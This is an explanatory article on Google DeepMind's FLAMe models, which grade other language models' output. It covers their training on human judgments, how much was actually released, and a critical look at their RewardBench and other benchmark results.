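# FLAMe: Google DeepMind's 2024 models for grading the output of other AI models

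## What is FLAMe, and why train a model to grade other models?

FLAMe, short for Foundational Large Autorater Models, is a family of three language models that grade text written by other language models. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and UMass Amherst posted a preprint about it on 15 July 2024. Vu, Krishna and colleagues presented the final paper, *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), that November at EMNLP, a major language processing conference.

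All three models have 24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and are based on PaLM-2-24B, a Google model that could already follow written instructions. The team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 5.3 million judgments that people had made in earlier studies, arranged as 102 quality assessment tasks. Each task is a grading assignment with its own text, context, criteria and answer format, such as deciding whether a news summary contains anything that the article does not.

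FLAMe itself is the general-purpose version, trained on the whole collection. FLAMe-RM is the same model after brief further training on four datasets of paired responses. The team chose these datasets with RewardBench in mind, a 2024 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. FLAMe-Opt-RM starts again from PaLM-2-24B and is trained on the collection in proportions tuned for RewardBench, using about a twenty-fifth as many examples as FLAMe.

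Summaries, poems and advice are harder to grade automatically than multiple-choice tests because they have no single right answer. Older automatic scores mostly work as if there were one. BLEU and ROUGE, long the default measures for translation and summarisation, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. If the reference is "The council will sell the sculpture to cover budget cuts," then "Short of money, the borough is putting the statue up for auction" scores close to zero, because the two sentences share little except the word "the". A copy of the reference with "not" added before "sell" still scores high, though it means the opposite.

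Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, call the low score for the good paraphrase a false negative, and consider these metrics prone to such errors. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TIGERScore*, raise the more basic problem that reference texts are hard to obtain in many applications. Before FLAMe, researchers had already trained metrics on human ratings to avoid relying on word counts, but each metric usually covered only one task, such as machine translation.

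People can grade open-ended text, and researchers still check automatic methods against human judgments. But human rating is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers to 80 questions. They found that people agreed with one another a little over 80% of the time, and no judge can match everyone's verdict when people disagree.

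### Autoraters, judges and reward models

An autorater is a model that grades text in place of a human rater. The easiest way to get one is to give a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 a question and some answers and ask it to judge them, without training it for the task. Zheng and colleagues called this LLM-as-a-Judge (LLM stands for large language model). In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

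A trained judge is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned specifically to grade text. FLAMe is one.

A reward model scores or ranks responses so that developers can train another model towards the better ones, or filter for them. The term describes a use, and it overlaps with the other terms. Many reward models read one response at a time and output a number. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI judges, reward models score each response independently and the higher score wins. FLAMe-RM, whose initials stand for "reward model", instead reads both responses together and writes its choice as text.

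Verdicts mostly come in two forms. Suppose there are two responses to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Response A is that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and response B is that the sky reflects the ocean. In pairwise evaluation, the judge compares both responses. Its output is "A" when the prompt is "Which response is more accurate?" In pointwise evaluation, the judge scores one response by itself. Its output might be "1" when the prompt is to rate the accuracy of response B from 1 to 5.

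Both forms have drawbacks. Comparing *n* chatbots in pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 match-ups for every question, which is 45 for ten chatbots and 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise grading needs only one verdict per response, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. Kim and colleagues add that the criterion matters in both forms, because a more specific standard may separate two responses that are both judged helpful.

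Although GPT-4 already agreed with people that often, researchers had practical reasons to train a separate judge. Kim and colleagues object that OpenAI does not disclose what GPT-4 learned from, that users have little control over it, and that the fees add up. Models like GPT-4 also show biases when they grade, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, a 2025 paper from Salesforce, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues write that researchers first prompted such models to grade, then found the biases, and then began to train specialised judges, often for only one or two kinds of grading. They place FLAMe in a group of "foundational" evaluators that followed, with more data and a wider range of tasks.

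### Human judgments or GPT-4's verdicts?

A model trained as a judge learns from examples of grading, which must come from people or another model. Several well-known judges from 2023 and 2024 learned from examples generated by GPT-4.

TIGERScore is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 42,000 error analyses written by GPT-4. Each analysis locates and explains the mistakes in a text and deducts between half a point and five points for each one. Simple filters removed about 35% of the raw data. GPT-4 then checked whether the remaining analyses were reasonable, which removed roughly another 15%.

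For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues used 100,000 pointwise examples and 200,000 pairwise ones, and had GPT-4 write feedback comparing the two responses in each pair. They trained one model on each format, then merged the models' parameters into a single judge.

Vu and colleagues chose not to use labels of this kind. They grant that models judge more consistently than people, but object that a model trained on another model's judgments can pick up its biases and hallucinations (made-up statements), and that the training may breach the other model's terms of service. Because new human judgments are expensive to collect, they proposed reusing those that other researchers had published under permissive licences. They acknowledge that these earlier studies followed different standards and criteria, which were often poorly documented. They hypothesised that a large and varied enough collection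 would teach a model general patterns of human judgment and reduce the effect of noise in any one dataset.

In their case against model-made labels, Vu and colleagues cite two works on copied errors. In one of them, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

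That finding is about chatbots and only partly applies to judges. Gudibande and colleagues also trained a model to imitate ChatGPT on one narrow job, answering factual questions about the contents of Wikipedia, and its accuracy quickly approached ChatGPT's. Grading is arguably closer to a narrow job than to everything a chatbot does, although a judge may still have to cover facts, code and safety. Human labels have a weakness too, since the raters misled by the imitators' style were people. Crowdworkers who lack the expertise or the time will accept fluent wrong answers, and a model that learns from their votes may well do the same.

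The Prometheus 2 paper, by Kim and colleagues, provides a more direct check by comparing judges on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses that people had also scored. It uses a correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4's scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, no training in grading | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.659 | 0.555 |
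| GPT-4 | – | 0.679 |

The student model agreed with GPT-4 more than with people, and it agreed with people less than GPT-4 did, which fits the worry about inherited flaws. But Mixtral, the model family it came from, agreed with people much less to begin with. Learning from GPT-4 therefore also brought the student closer to human opinion, so the argument that such labels are harmful looks weaker than the argument that they limit how good a student can become.

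The legal point rests on *OctoPack* (2023), a paper on models that write code. It quotes OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use the service's output to develop competing models, and classes any model trained on that output as unusable for commercial purposes in practice. However, it qualifies the prohibition with the phrase "depending on legal interpretation". The clause presumably matters more to Google, which competes with OpenAI, than to a university group. Google also has its own terms for generative AI, which Vu and colleagues cite alongside OpenAI's.

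Some later developers used more than human labels. In 2025, Xu and colleagues gathered 2.5 million examples for their own judges. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets that people or leading AI models had annotated. They made the rest by planting errors in correct function calls (the commands a model uses to operate other software) or by sampling answers to questions with a known solution and marking them against it. This eases the dispute somewhat for answers that can be checked, because the labels don't depend on a rater's taste or GPT-4's, but it doesn't help with grading a poem.

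### What did Google release?

Less of FLAMe was released than the publicity suggested. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind develops open-source AI to tackle biases in evaluating language models* has the subheading "Researchers release FLAMe for free", but further down it reports only that the researchers planned to make the training data and the models public.

Vu and colleagues had planned to release the data, and in the EMNLP paper they wrote that it was available on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The address they gave leads to Google's *flame-collection* (2024), a dataset page whose README, the file that normally describes a dataset, dates from 23 September 2024 and is 30 bytes long. In a copy from February 2025, the README contains only a licence line, "cc-by-4.0". On 20 March 2025, four months after the conference, the page still had a single commit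 (one recorded upload) and held only the README and a small configuration file, without the 5.3 million judgments. Google may have added them since.

The underlying datasets are public and the paper lists them, so a patient outsider could collect them again. But the outsider would lack the team's cleaned-up common format and its handwritten instructions for each task, which took three to four hours per dataset.

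The EMNLP paper announces a release of the data but not of the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the models. Hugging Face has a page for the paper, which Vu submitted in July 2024. A commenter there asked whether the team planned to open-source anything, and a copy of the page from 12 March 2026 shows no reply and no linked model or dataset. The lack of links is only weak evidence against a release, since a link appears only if the uploader cites the paper in a README. VT LLMs, the Hugging Face page of Vu's present group at Virginia Tech, listed no public models in June 2026, and its one dataset is unrelated to FLAMe.

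Google was always less likely to release FLAMe's weights, because FLAMe is a modified PaLM-2-24B and releasing it would have meant releasing a proprietary model. Vu and colleagues also describe FLAMe as trained solely on permissively licensed data. This is true of the grading examples they added, but may not be true of the data Google had already used to train PaLM 2. Kim and colleagues, who trained Prometheus 2 on output from GPT-4, made its models, code and data public.

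## How was FLAMe trained?

Google trained FLAMe on a new collection of data, using a method that was mostly standard by 2024. Vu and colleagues list 55 training datasets, several of them parts of a larger one, and made 102 tasks from them. One dataset can supply several tasks. For example, HelpSteer has separate human ratings of a response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the team could make a task of each. Similar tasks from different datasets are counted separately, so the collection covers fewer than 102 distinct kinds of judgment. The team kept another 53 tasks for testing.

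For each dataset, the team read the original study, asked the researchers about anything unclear, extracted the human ratings and wrote instructions for the task, following the original raters' instructions where these were available. Each dataset took three to four hours, so all 55 would have taken about 165 to 220 hours, far less than collecting millions of new ratings would take.

Vu and colleagues divide the 5.3 million examples into four types:

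| Type of task | Share of examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 38.8% | Which of these two responses is more helpful? |
| Classification | 34.9% | Does the response follow the instructions, yes or no? |
| Pointwise | 13.3% | How coherent is the response, from 1 to 5? |
| Open-ended | 13.0% | Why is response A better than response B? |

General quality, such as helpfulness or fluency, is the subject of 40.7% of the examples, and factual accuracy is the subject of 29.3%. Safety makes up 10.3%, code 9.8% and mathematics 3.2%. The remaining 6.7%, or about 355,000 examples, are human-written answers to ordinary instructions and involve no grading. The team added them so that the model would keep its general ability to follow instructions.

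Calling the training data "5.3 million human judgments" is slightly generous. The coding tasks pair a correct program with a buggy one, and the mathematics tasks pair a correct solution with a wrong one, so the verdict depends on correctness rather than a rater's preference. Some of the factual data also did not originally involve grading AI output. MNLI, for example, is an older dataset in which people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, and the team adapted it to test whether a source supports a claim.

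### One format for every task

The team rewrote every task so that both the question and the answer were plain text, an idea from T5, an earlier Google model. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that a single training procedure could cover summarising, classifying and predicting numerical scores, as long as every answer was a string of text, such as the character "4" for a rating of 4.

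Vu and colleagues illustrate the format with an example in three blocks:

- **INSTRUCTIONS** asks whether everything in a summary comes from a given news article. It tells the model to answer yes or no and to explain why, and it names the two fields to fill in, "answer" and "explanation".
- **CONTEXT** contains the article and the summary. The article is about Tower Hamlets, a London council that planned to sell a Henry Moore bronze, *Draped Seated Woman*, because of budget cuts. The summary describes the work as a woman sitting on a concrete plinth.
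- **EVALUATION** contains the human verdict. The answer is no, because the article doesn't mention a concrete plinth.

During training, the model receives the first two blocks and has to produce the third. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human verdict more likely. Users can apply the model to a new kind of grading task without further training by writing a new INSTRUCTIONS block.

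The verdict comes before the explanation, and a language model writes from left to right. In this example, it writes "no" before giving any reasons, so the explanation can justify the verdict but can't change it.

### Three recipes

| Model | Starting point | Training data | Steps | Batch size | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe | PaLM-2-24B | 102 tasks, weighted by size | 30,000 | 32 | 960,000 |
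| FLAMe-RM | FLAMe | Four pairwise datasets | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | PaLM-2-24B | 102 tasks, reweighted | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |

A step is one adjustment of the parameters, and the batch size is the number of training sequences used in each step. Vu and colleagues give the number of steps and the batch size. The last column is the product of the two and does not come from the paper.

By that count, FLAMe trained on at most 960,000 examples, less than a fifth of the collection. The count assumes one example per sequence, which may be wrong. Google researchers often packed several short examples into one sequence. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) did this, as did *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), which also used a batch size of 32. Vu and colleagues don't mention packing. Even with packing, they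 would have needed five or six examples per sequence to cover all 5.3 million.

Which examples the model trained on depended on the mixture weights. A mixture weight is the number that sets how often training draws on one task relative to the others. For FLAMe, a task's weight was the number of examples in it, up to a cap of 65,536 (2 to the power of 16). Raffel and colleagues had introduced this scheme for T5. If a task has *e* examples and the cap is *K*, then:

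chance of drawing the task = min(*e*, *K*) ÷ (sum of min(*e*, *K*) over all tasks)

The cap reduces how often tasks from larger datasets come up in training, as two of FLAMe's sources illustrate. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes 361,903 pairs of answers, with expert comparisons of their helpfulness and harmlessness. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* describes about 33,000 conversations from a website where people vote between two chatbots. If the team used both datasets in full, a BeaverTails task would come up about eleven times as often as the Chatbot Arena task without the cap, but only about twice as often with it.

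Weighting all tasks equally worked badly for T5. In tests by Raffel and colleagues, the model scored 76.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with equal weights and between 79.8 and 81.7 with various caps. They suggest that, with equal weights, it may have memorised the small tasks and trained too little on the large ones. FLAMe's cap was the lowest they had tried, although the best cap for T5 may not be the best for a collection of grading tasks.

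FLAMe-RM needed much less training. The team trained the finished FLAMe for 50 more steps, or about 400 examples, split equally among HelpSteer for chat, PRM800K for mathematics, CommitPack for code and HH-RLHF Harmlessness for safety. They stopped so early because FLAMe had already trained on these datasets, and so few examples probably changed the model's emphasis more than its knowledge. Raffel and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning a model after training it on a mixture of datasets could offset some of the harm from badly chosen dataset weights.

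### Choosing the weights for FLAMe-Opt-RM

The capped weights reflect how large a task is and not how useful it is. Vu and colleagues suspected that FLAMe was training too rarely on the tasks that would help it most on RewardBench. But there are far too many ways of setting 102 weights to try them all, so they estimated the value of each task separately. They called their method tail-patch fine-tuning, a tail-patch being a short extra round of training on a single task. It has five steps:

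1. The team chose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training on the ordinary mixture. It did reasonably well on RewardBench but had room to improve. They expected a copy that was already familiar with the mixture to give better results than the original PaLM-2-24B.
2. They trained this copy on one task alone for up to 3,000 steps, and did the same for every other task.
3. They rated the effect of each task on five RewardBench categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Math, Coding and Safety. A large and stable improvement earned +2, a slight one +1, no clear change 0, and a large drop −1.
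4. They sorted the tasks into seven bundles. Tasks with a total of at least 5, out of a possible 10, were "generally helpful". Each category also had a bundle for the tasks that helped it most and took the model past a set accuracy, such as 66% on Chat Hard or 99.8% on Math. Everything else went into "others".
5. They gave each task a weight of 100,000 for being generally helpful, 30,000 for each category bundle it belonged to, or 3,000 if it was in "others".

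A task that belongs to more than one bundle gets the sum of their weights. For example, a generally helpful task that is also in the Chat Hard and Safety bundles has a weight of 100,000 + 2 × 30,000 = 160,000, so training samples it about 53 times as often as a task in "others". The one exception is that the team gave a fixed weight of 200,000 to each of the two most helpful tasks in Chat Hard, Coding and Safety, where the model was weakest.

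Training PaLM-2-24B on this new mixture produced FLAMe-Opt-RM.

Vu and colleagues overstate the method when they write that it finds the "optimal proportions" of the datasets. They say they chose the weights by intuition and did not tune them much. They also give no numerical cut-offs for a "significant" or a "slight" improvement, so another team could rate the same results differently. Because each tail-patch tests a task alone, the method can't detect overlap between tasks. Two tasks that teach the same thing could both receive a high weight, although the second adds little after the first. A task that did harm everywhere would still stay in the mixture, with a weight of 3,000. The method is better described as a sensible way to find improved weights for one target, RewardBench.

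*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) later used "tail-patch" more narrowly, to mean one training step on a single example. Its score measures how much that step increases the model's probability of stating a particular fact. FLAMe's version is much coarser because it measures how training on a whole task for thousands of steps affects accuracy.

### Was FLAMe-Opt-RM cheaper to train?

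The claim that FLAMe-Opt-RM used about 25 times fewer examples than FLAMe holds for the final training run, which used 40,000 examples compared with FLAMe's 960,000, a ratio of 24. Packing would not change the ratio much if the team packed both runs the same way.

But the claim leaves out the search for the weights. The search took up to 3,000 steps on each of 102 tasks, or up to 306,000 steps in total, about ten times as many as FLAMe's training run. The paper doesn't give the batch size for the search. If it was 8, as for FLAMe-Opt-RM, the search used up to 2.4 million examples, about two and a half times as many as FLAMe. Anyone who wanted only one model for RewardBench would have used less compute by training FLAMe.

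One of the paper's two replies is that the search has to happen only once for each application. That helps a company that trains many models for the same purpose. Each model needs 920,000 fewer examples than FLAMe, so at a batch size of 8, the savings would make up for the search by the third model. A new application needs a new search.

The other reply is that the search could use smaller models. This could save much more, but only if the same tasks help both a small model and one with 24 billion parameters. That is plausible, but Vu and colleagues don't report testing it.

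Training FLAMe-RM from an existing FLAMe model required no search and only about 400 more examples, yet FLAMe-RM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for FLAMe-Opt-RM. Vu and colleagues say that more training improved FLAMe-Opt-RM further, but they did not submit those results to the benchmark's public leaderboard. They also say they wanted to show how to adapt the mixture to a chosen target rather than get the highest score.

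### Technical limits

All three models have a context length of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 words of English. In a pairwise task, the instructions, the user's question and both responses must fit within this limit. Two full-length essays would be too long, as would a long report with its summary. Vu and colleagues warn that the models may do badly on long texts because of this limit.

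They give the same warning about other languages, because most of the training data is in English. SEAHORSE, a collection of ratings of summaries in several languages, is one exception, but the team left broader multilingual training for later.

FLAMe's training was entirely supervised, so the models learned only to reproduce the verdicts and explanations in their training data. Vu and colleagues name two alternatives for future work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Either method could have trained FLAMe on comparisons between good and bad explanations of a verdict. Instead, it had only the recorded explanation to copy, and most of its tasks had none.

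## Did FLAMe judge better than GPT-4?

FLAMe judged better than GPT-4 on some tests, mostly by small margins. The best-known result is on RewardBench, where FLAMe-RM scored 87.8% in July 2024. GPT-4-0125, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, scored 85.9%, and the newer GPT-4o scored 84.7%.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put together 2,985 prompts, each with two responses. One response is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The judge has to pick the better one, so guessing scores 50%. There are four categories:

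| Category | Pairs | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Pick the better answer to an open-ended question, often where a strong model competes with a much weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly, reject a well-written answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Prefer a refusal if the request is harmful, but an answer if it only sounds harmful |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Tell a correct mathematics solution or program from a wrong one |

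The overall score is the average of the four category scores, and mathematics and code each make up half of the Reasoning score. Vu and colleagues left out RewardBench's section of older test sets because FLAMe had trained on three of the four datasets in that section.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 92.2 | 93.6 |
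| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B | 90.4 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 88.1 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| FLAMe-RM | 87.8 | 92.2 | 75.7 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 87.0 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| FLAMe | 86.0 | 94.7 | 66.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 85.9 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| PaLM-2-24B, before FLAMe training | 62.9 | 89.9 | 61.2 | 55.3 | 45.2 |

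FLAMe-RM ranked sixth on the public leaderboard on 15 July 2024. Among generative models, which write their verdict as text, it came second to Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro. Vu and colleagues call it the best generative model trained only on permissively licensed data, which excludes Gemini. ArmoRM, a reward model a third the size of FLAMe-RM, also beat it. Still, training on human judgments raised PaLM-2-24B's score by 23 points, from far below GPT-4's to slightly above it.

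### Where the lead came from

FLAMe-RM was 6.9 points ahead of GPT-4-0125 on Reasoning, 2.4 ahead on Safety and 1.4 ahead on Chat Hard, but 3.1 behind on Chat. Its overall lead, the average of these four differences, was 1.9 points, but would be 0.2 points without Reasoning.

Most of the Reasoning lead must come from mathematics. Lambert and colleagues report that GPT-4-0125 scored about 97.6% on code but only 76.3% on mathematics. Even with a perfect score on code, FLAMe-RM would have needed 87.6% on mathematics to average 93.8%, so it was at least 11 points ahead on the 447 mathematics pairs. Those pairs make up an eighth of the overall score and therefore account for at least 1.4 points of the 1.9-point overall lead.

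FLAMe's training data included pairs very similar to those in RewardBench's mathematics and code questions. Each mathematics question sets a reference solution from PRM800K against a model's incorrect solution. Vu and colleagues built training pairs from PRM800K in almost the same way, and it was also one of the four datasets in FLAMe-RM's extra training. The code questions come from HumanEvalPack, which the OctoPack paper introduced alongside CommitPack, one of FLAMe's training datasets. Both the code questions and the CommitPack training pairs require the judge to choose between correct and faulty code, and FLAMe's training data covered all six of the test's programming languages.

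In the preprint, Vu and colleagues write that none of the tasks in their held-out benchmarks were in the training data, but they don't describe checking for individual problems that appear in both. Even without such overlap, FLAMe had trained on tasks similar to those in the Reasoning category. PaLM-2-24B scored 45.2% in that category before the training and 94.7% after, by far the largest gain in any category.

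The mathematics pairs also have a flaw, which Vu and colleagues themselves found. The longer solution is better in only 6.5% of them, so a judge that always picked the shorter solution would score about 93%, far above GPT-4-0125. The longer response is better in 79.1% of Chat pairs, 29.6% of Chat Hard, 35.7% of code and 41.9% of Safety. A program that used only the category and the lengths of the responses could score up to about 72% overall, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 64.5%.

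This is partly an unintended result of Lambert and colleagues wanting the better response to be similar in length or shorter, so that a bias toward long answers would not raise a judge's score. They also warned that the format of the reasoning questions might contain misleading cues. Vu and colleagues found misleading cues in the wording too. In Safety, "sorry" appears nearly 23% more often in the better responses, and in mathematics, words such as "need" and "find" appear mostly in the wrong solutions.

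One small model's results suggest that these cues matter. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant scored 95.1% on RewardBench's mathematics problems, 19 points above GPT-4-0125. It scored between 49% and 68% on code, depending on the programming language, and 48.7% on Chat Hard, slightly worse than guessing. It is unlikely to be better at mathematics than GPT-4. FLAMe-RM may have learned to rely on the same cues from its PRM800K pairs, although Vu and colleagues don't report a test for this.

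### Eight benchmarks out of twelve

Vu and colleagues claim more broadly that FLAMe models beat popular proprietary judges on 8 of 12 benchmarks. They compared their three models with four proprietary ones (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-0125, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) and two with public weights (Llama-3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B).

| Benchmark and subject | GPT-4-0125 | Best of the six rivals | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
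|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mixed | 85.9 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact, claims checked against a source | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| SummFeedback, summaries | 46.5 | 50.8 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, chatbot responses | 49.6 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 53.1 |
| RankGen, continuations of a text | 62.5 | 66.0 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| CoPoet, poems | 56.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 52.9 |
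| ContrSearch, continuations of a text | 55.8 | 57.5 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 48.7 |
| HHH, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 94.6 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| Dipper, paraphrases | 45.0 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| LitTrans, literary translations | 67.6 | 72.7 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| LFQAEval, long answers | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 69.5 |
| HelpSteer, chatbot responses | 37.9 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 35.9 |

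The count of eight is correct, but it uses the best result from the three FLAMe models on each benchmark, and no single model won all eight. FLAMe beat every proprietary rival on six benchmarks, or on five if Llama-3-70B is included as a rival. FLAMe-RM won six and tied on ContrSearch, and FLAMe-Opt-RM won three.

On the other hand, each FLAMe model had to beat the best of several rivals, which is harder than beating GPT-4 alone. Against GPT-4-0125, FLAMe-RM won nine benchmarks, tied on LitTrans, and lost on HHH and LFQAEval, while FLAMe won seven and lost five. Against GPT-4o, FLAMe-RM won seven, tied one, and lost four. By this count, FLAMe-RM looks like the better judge, and its lead over GPT-4-0125 is larger than the "8 of 12" claim suggests.

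Some of FLAMe's wins were on benchmarks that share a dataset with its training. HelpSteer is a held-in benchmark, since FLAMe had trained on other examples from that dataset. SummFeedback counts as held-out, but one of the training tasks uses the same dataset. Vu and colleagues trained on the comparisons between summaries and kept the ratings of single summaries for the test. The twelve-benchmark comparison leaves out Gemini-1.5-Pro, the only generative model to beat FLAMe-RM on RewardBench.

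Every judge also received the same instructions, in the format that FLAMe had trained on. This kept the test uniform but may have favoured FLAMe. GPT-4o scored only 30.9% on SummFeedback, 20 points below Llama-3-70B. This is more likely because it used the rating scale in an unusual way than because it could not judge summaries.

### How much could be chance?

To save on fees, Vu and colleagues tested at most 256 random examples per task, except on RewardBench. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of examples. For a score of 57% on 256 examples:

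√(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 256) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. The true figure is probably lower because judges tend to get the same examples wrong, but calculating it requires results for each example, which the paper doesn't include. As a rule of thumb, a gap should be at least about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it.

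Several of the eight wins fall well short of that. FLAMe-RM won CoPoet by 0.6 points. All the scores on that benchmark fit a test of 153 examples, so the margin was probably one answer, 88 correct against 87. FLAMe won AlpacaFarm by 2.7 points, or seven examples out of 256, and FLAMe-Opt-RM won RankGen by 3.5 points, or nine examples.

LLM-AggreFact combines ten datasets, so its scores are steadier, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. But FLAMe led GPT-4-0125 by only 0.5 points, 81.1 to 80.6. FLAMe had a larger lead on claims from Wikipedia (77.7 to 71.6) but trailed on long answers (72.7 to 77.3), the same kind of text on which it lost in LFQAEval.

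FLAMe's clearest win on a held-out benchmark is on ContrSearch, where it scored 69.9 and the best rivals scored 57.5. Those scores are consistent with a test of only 113 examples, so the gap would be about twice its standard error. FLAMe-RM, the same model after 50 more training steps, scored 57.5, so either FLAMe's skill at this task was fragile or its score was partly luck. The 7.1-point win on HelpSteer is more reliable because that benchmark has five tasks, but it is the held-in benchmark.

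The losses are just as uncertain. The best FLAMe model trailed by 3.2 points on both HHH and LitTrans, 2.8 on LFQAEval and 2.3 on Dipper. On HHH, that gap is about seven of 221 questions.

RewardBench is larger. If the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between FLAMe-RM and GPT-4-0125 is about 1 point, so FLAMe-RM's 1.9-point lead is probably not just luck. The mathematics pairs are a bigger reason to doubt the lead than the sample size is.

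### Picking the best of ten programs

Vu and colleagues also tested whether FLAMe could pick out working programs. Three older code-writing models each wrote ten programs for every problem in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. FLAMe compared the ten programs in pairs, and the researchers ran the overall winner to see whether it worked. The ceiling is the score of a perfect judge, which would pick a working program whenever at least one of the ten worked.

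| Choice of program | CodeGen-16B | davinci-002 | InCoder-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 21.2% | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| FLAMe | 31.1% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| FLAMe-RM | 29.9% | 23.2% | 21.3% |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 29.3% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Ceiling | 46.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

FLAMe closed nearly 40% of the gap to the ceiling for CodeGen-16B and half of it for InCoder-6B, but only 11% for davinci-002. Working programs were harder to find in davinci-002's output. On the problems it solved at least once, only about 28% of its attempts worked, compared with 45% for CodeGen-16B and 50% for InCoder-6B. FLAMe-Opt-RM raised davinci-002's score by only 0.7 points.

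FLAMe's Reasoning score on RewardBench implies that it judged at least 89% of the code pairs correctly. Yet when CodeGen-16B had written at least one working program, FLAMe picked a working one only about two-thirds of the time. Part of the difference is that FLAMe had to choose among ten programs instead of two. Flawed programs written by a model may also be harder to judge than correct programs to which someone has added a bug.

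The experiment supports the claim that FLAMe is useful, but it can't show whether FLAMe is better than GPT-4, because it tested no other judge. Vu and colleagues deliberately chose weak code-writing models, partly because developers of newer models had used HumanEval so heavily.

### Tuning on the test

FLAMe-Opt-RM's RewardBench score also warrants caution because the team chose the model's mixture weights by measuring how training on each task changed accuracy on RewardBench itself. Researchers normally make such choices using a separate development set, so that the final test contains only unseen questions.

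Vu and colleagues acknowledge and defend this. RewardBench had no development set, and they couldn't use their other benchmarks as one because, in early experiments, scores on those benchmarks correlated only weakly with scores on RewardBench. They also argue that the model's strong results on other benchmarks show that it had not overfitted, or adapted too closely, to RewardBench.

The last argument is weak. If a model's RewardBench score is a poor guide to its results on other benchmarks, then those results are weak evidence about whether its RewardBench score is inflated. The results aren't especially strong either. Outside RewardBench, FLAMe-Opt-RM did worse than plain FLAMe on seven benchmarks, better on three and equally well on one, though it had trained on far fewer examples.

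The team could also have split RewardBench to make a development set. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests written grading guidance for AI judges, splits RewardBench's successor this way. It uses 100 cases from each of five categories to develop the guidance and tests it on the rest.

FLAMe-RM is less exposed to this problem, but the team chose its four extra datasets to suit RewardBench. Compared with FLAMe, both specialised models gained about 10 points on Chat Hard, where the better answer is usually shorter, and lost 2.5 on Chat, where it is usually longer. A mild shift towards shorter answers would produce this pattern. A closer reading of the question would also produce at least the gain on Chat Hard, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

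### Harder tests since 2024

Later benchmarks address some of these flaws. *RM-Bench* (2024) covers similar subjects, but it takes both responses from the same strong model and adds versions in different styles, which reveals judges that choose based on style.

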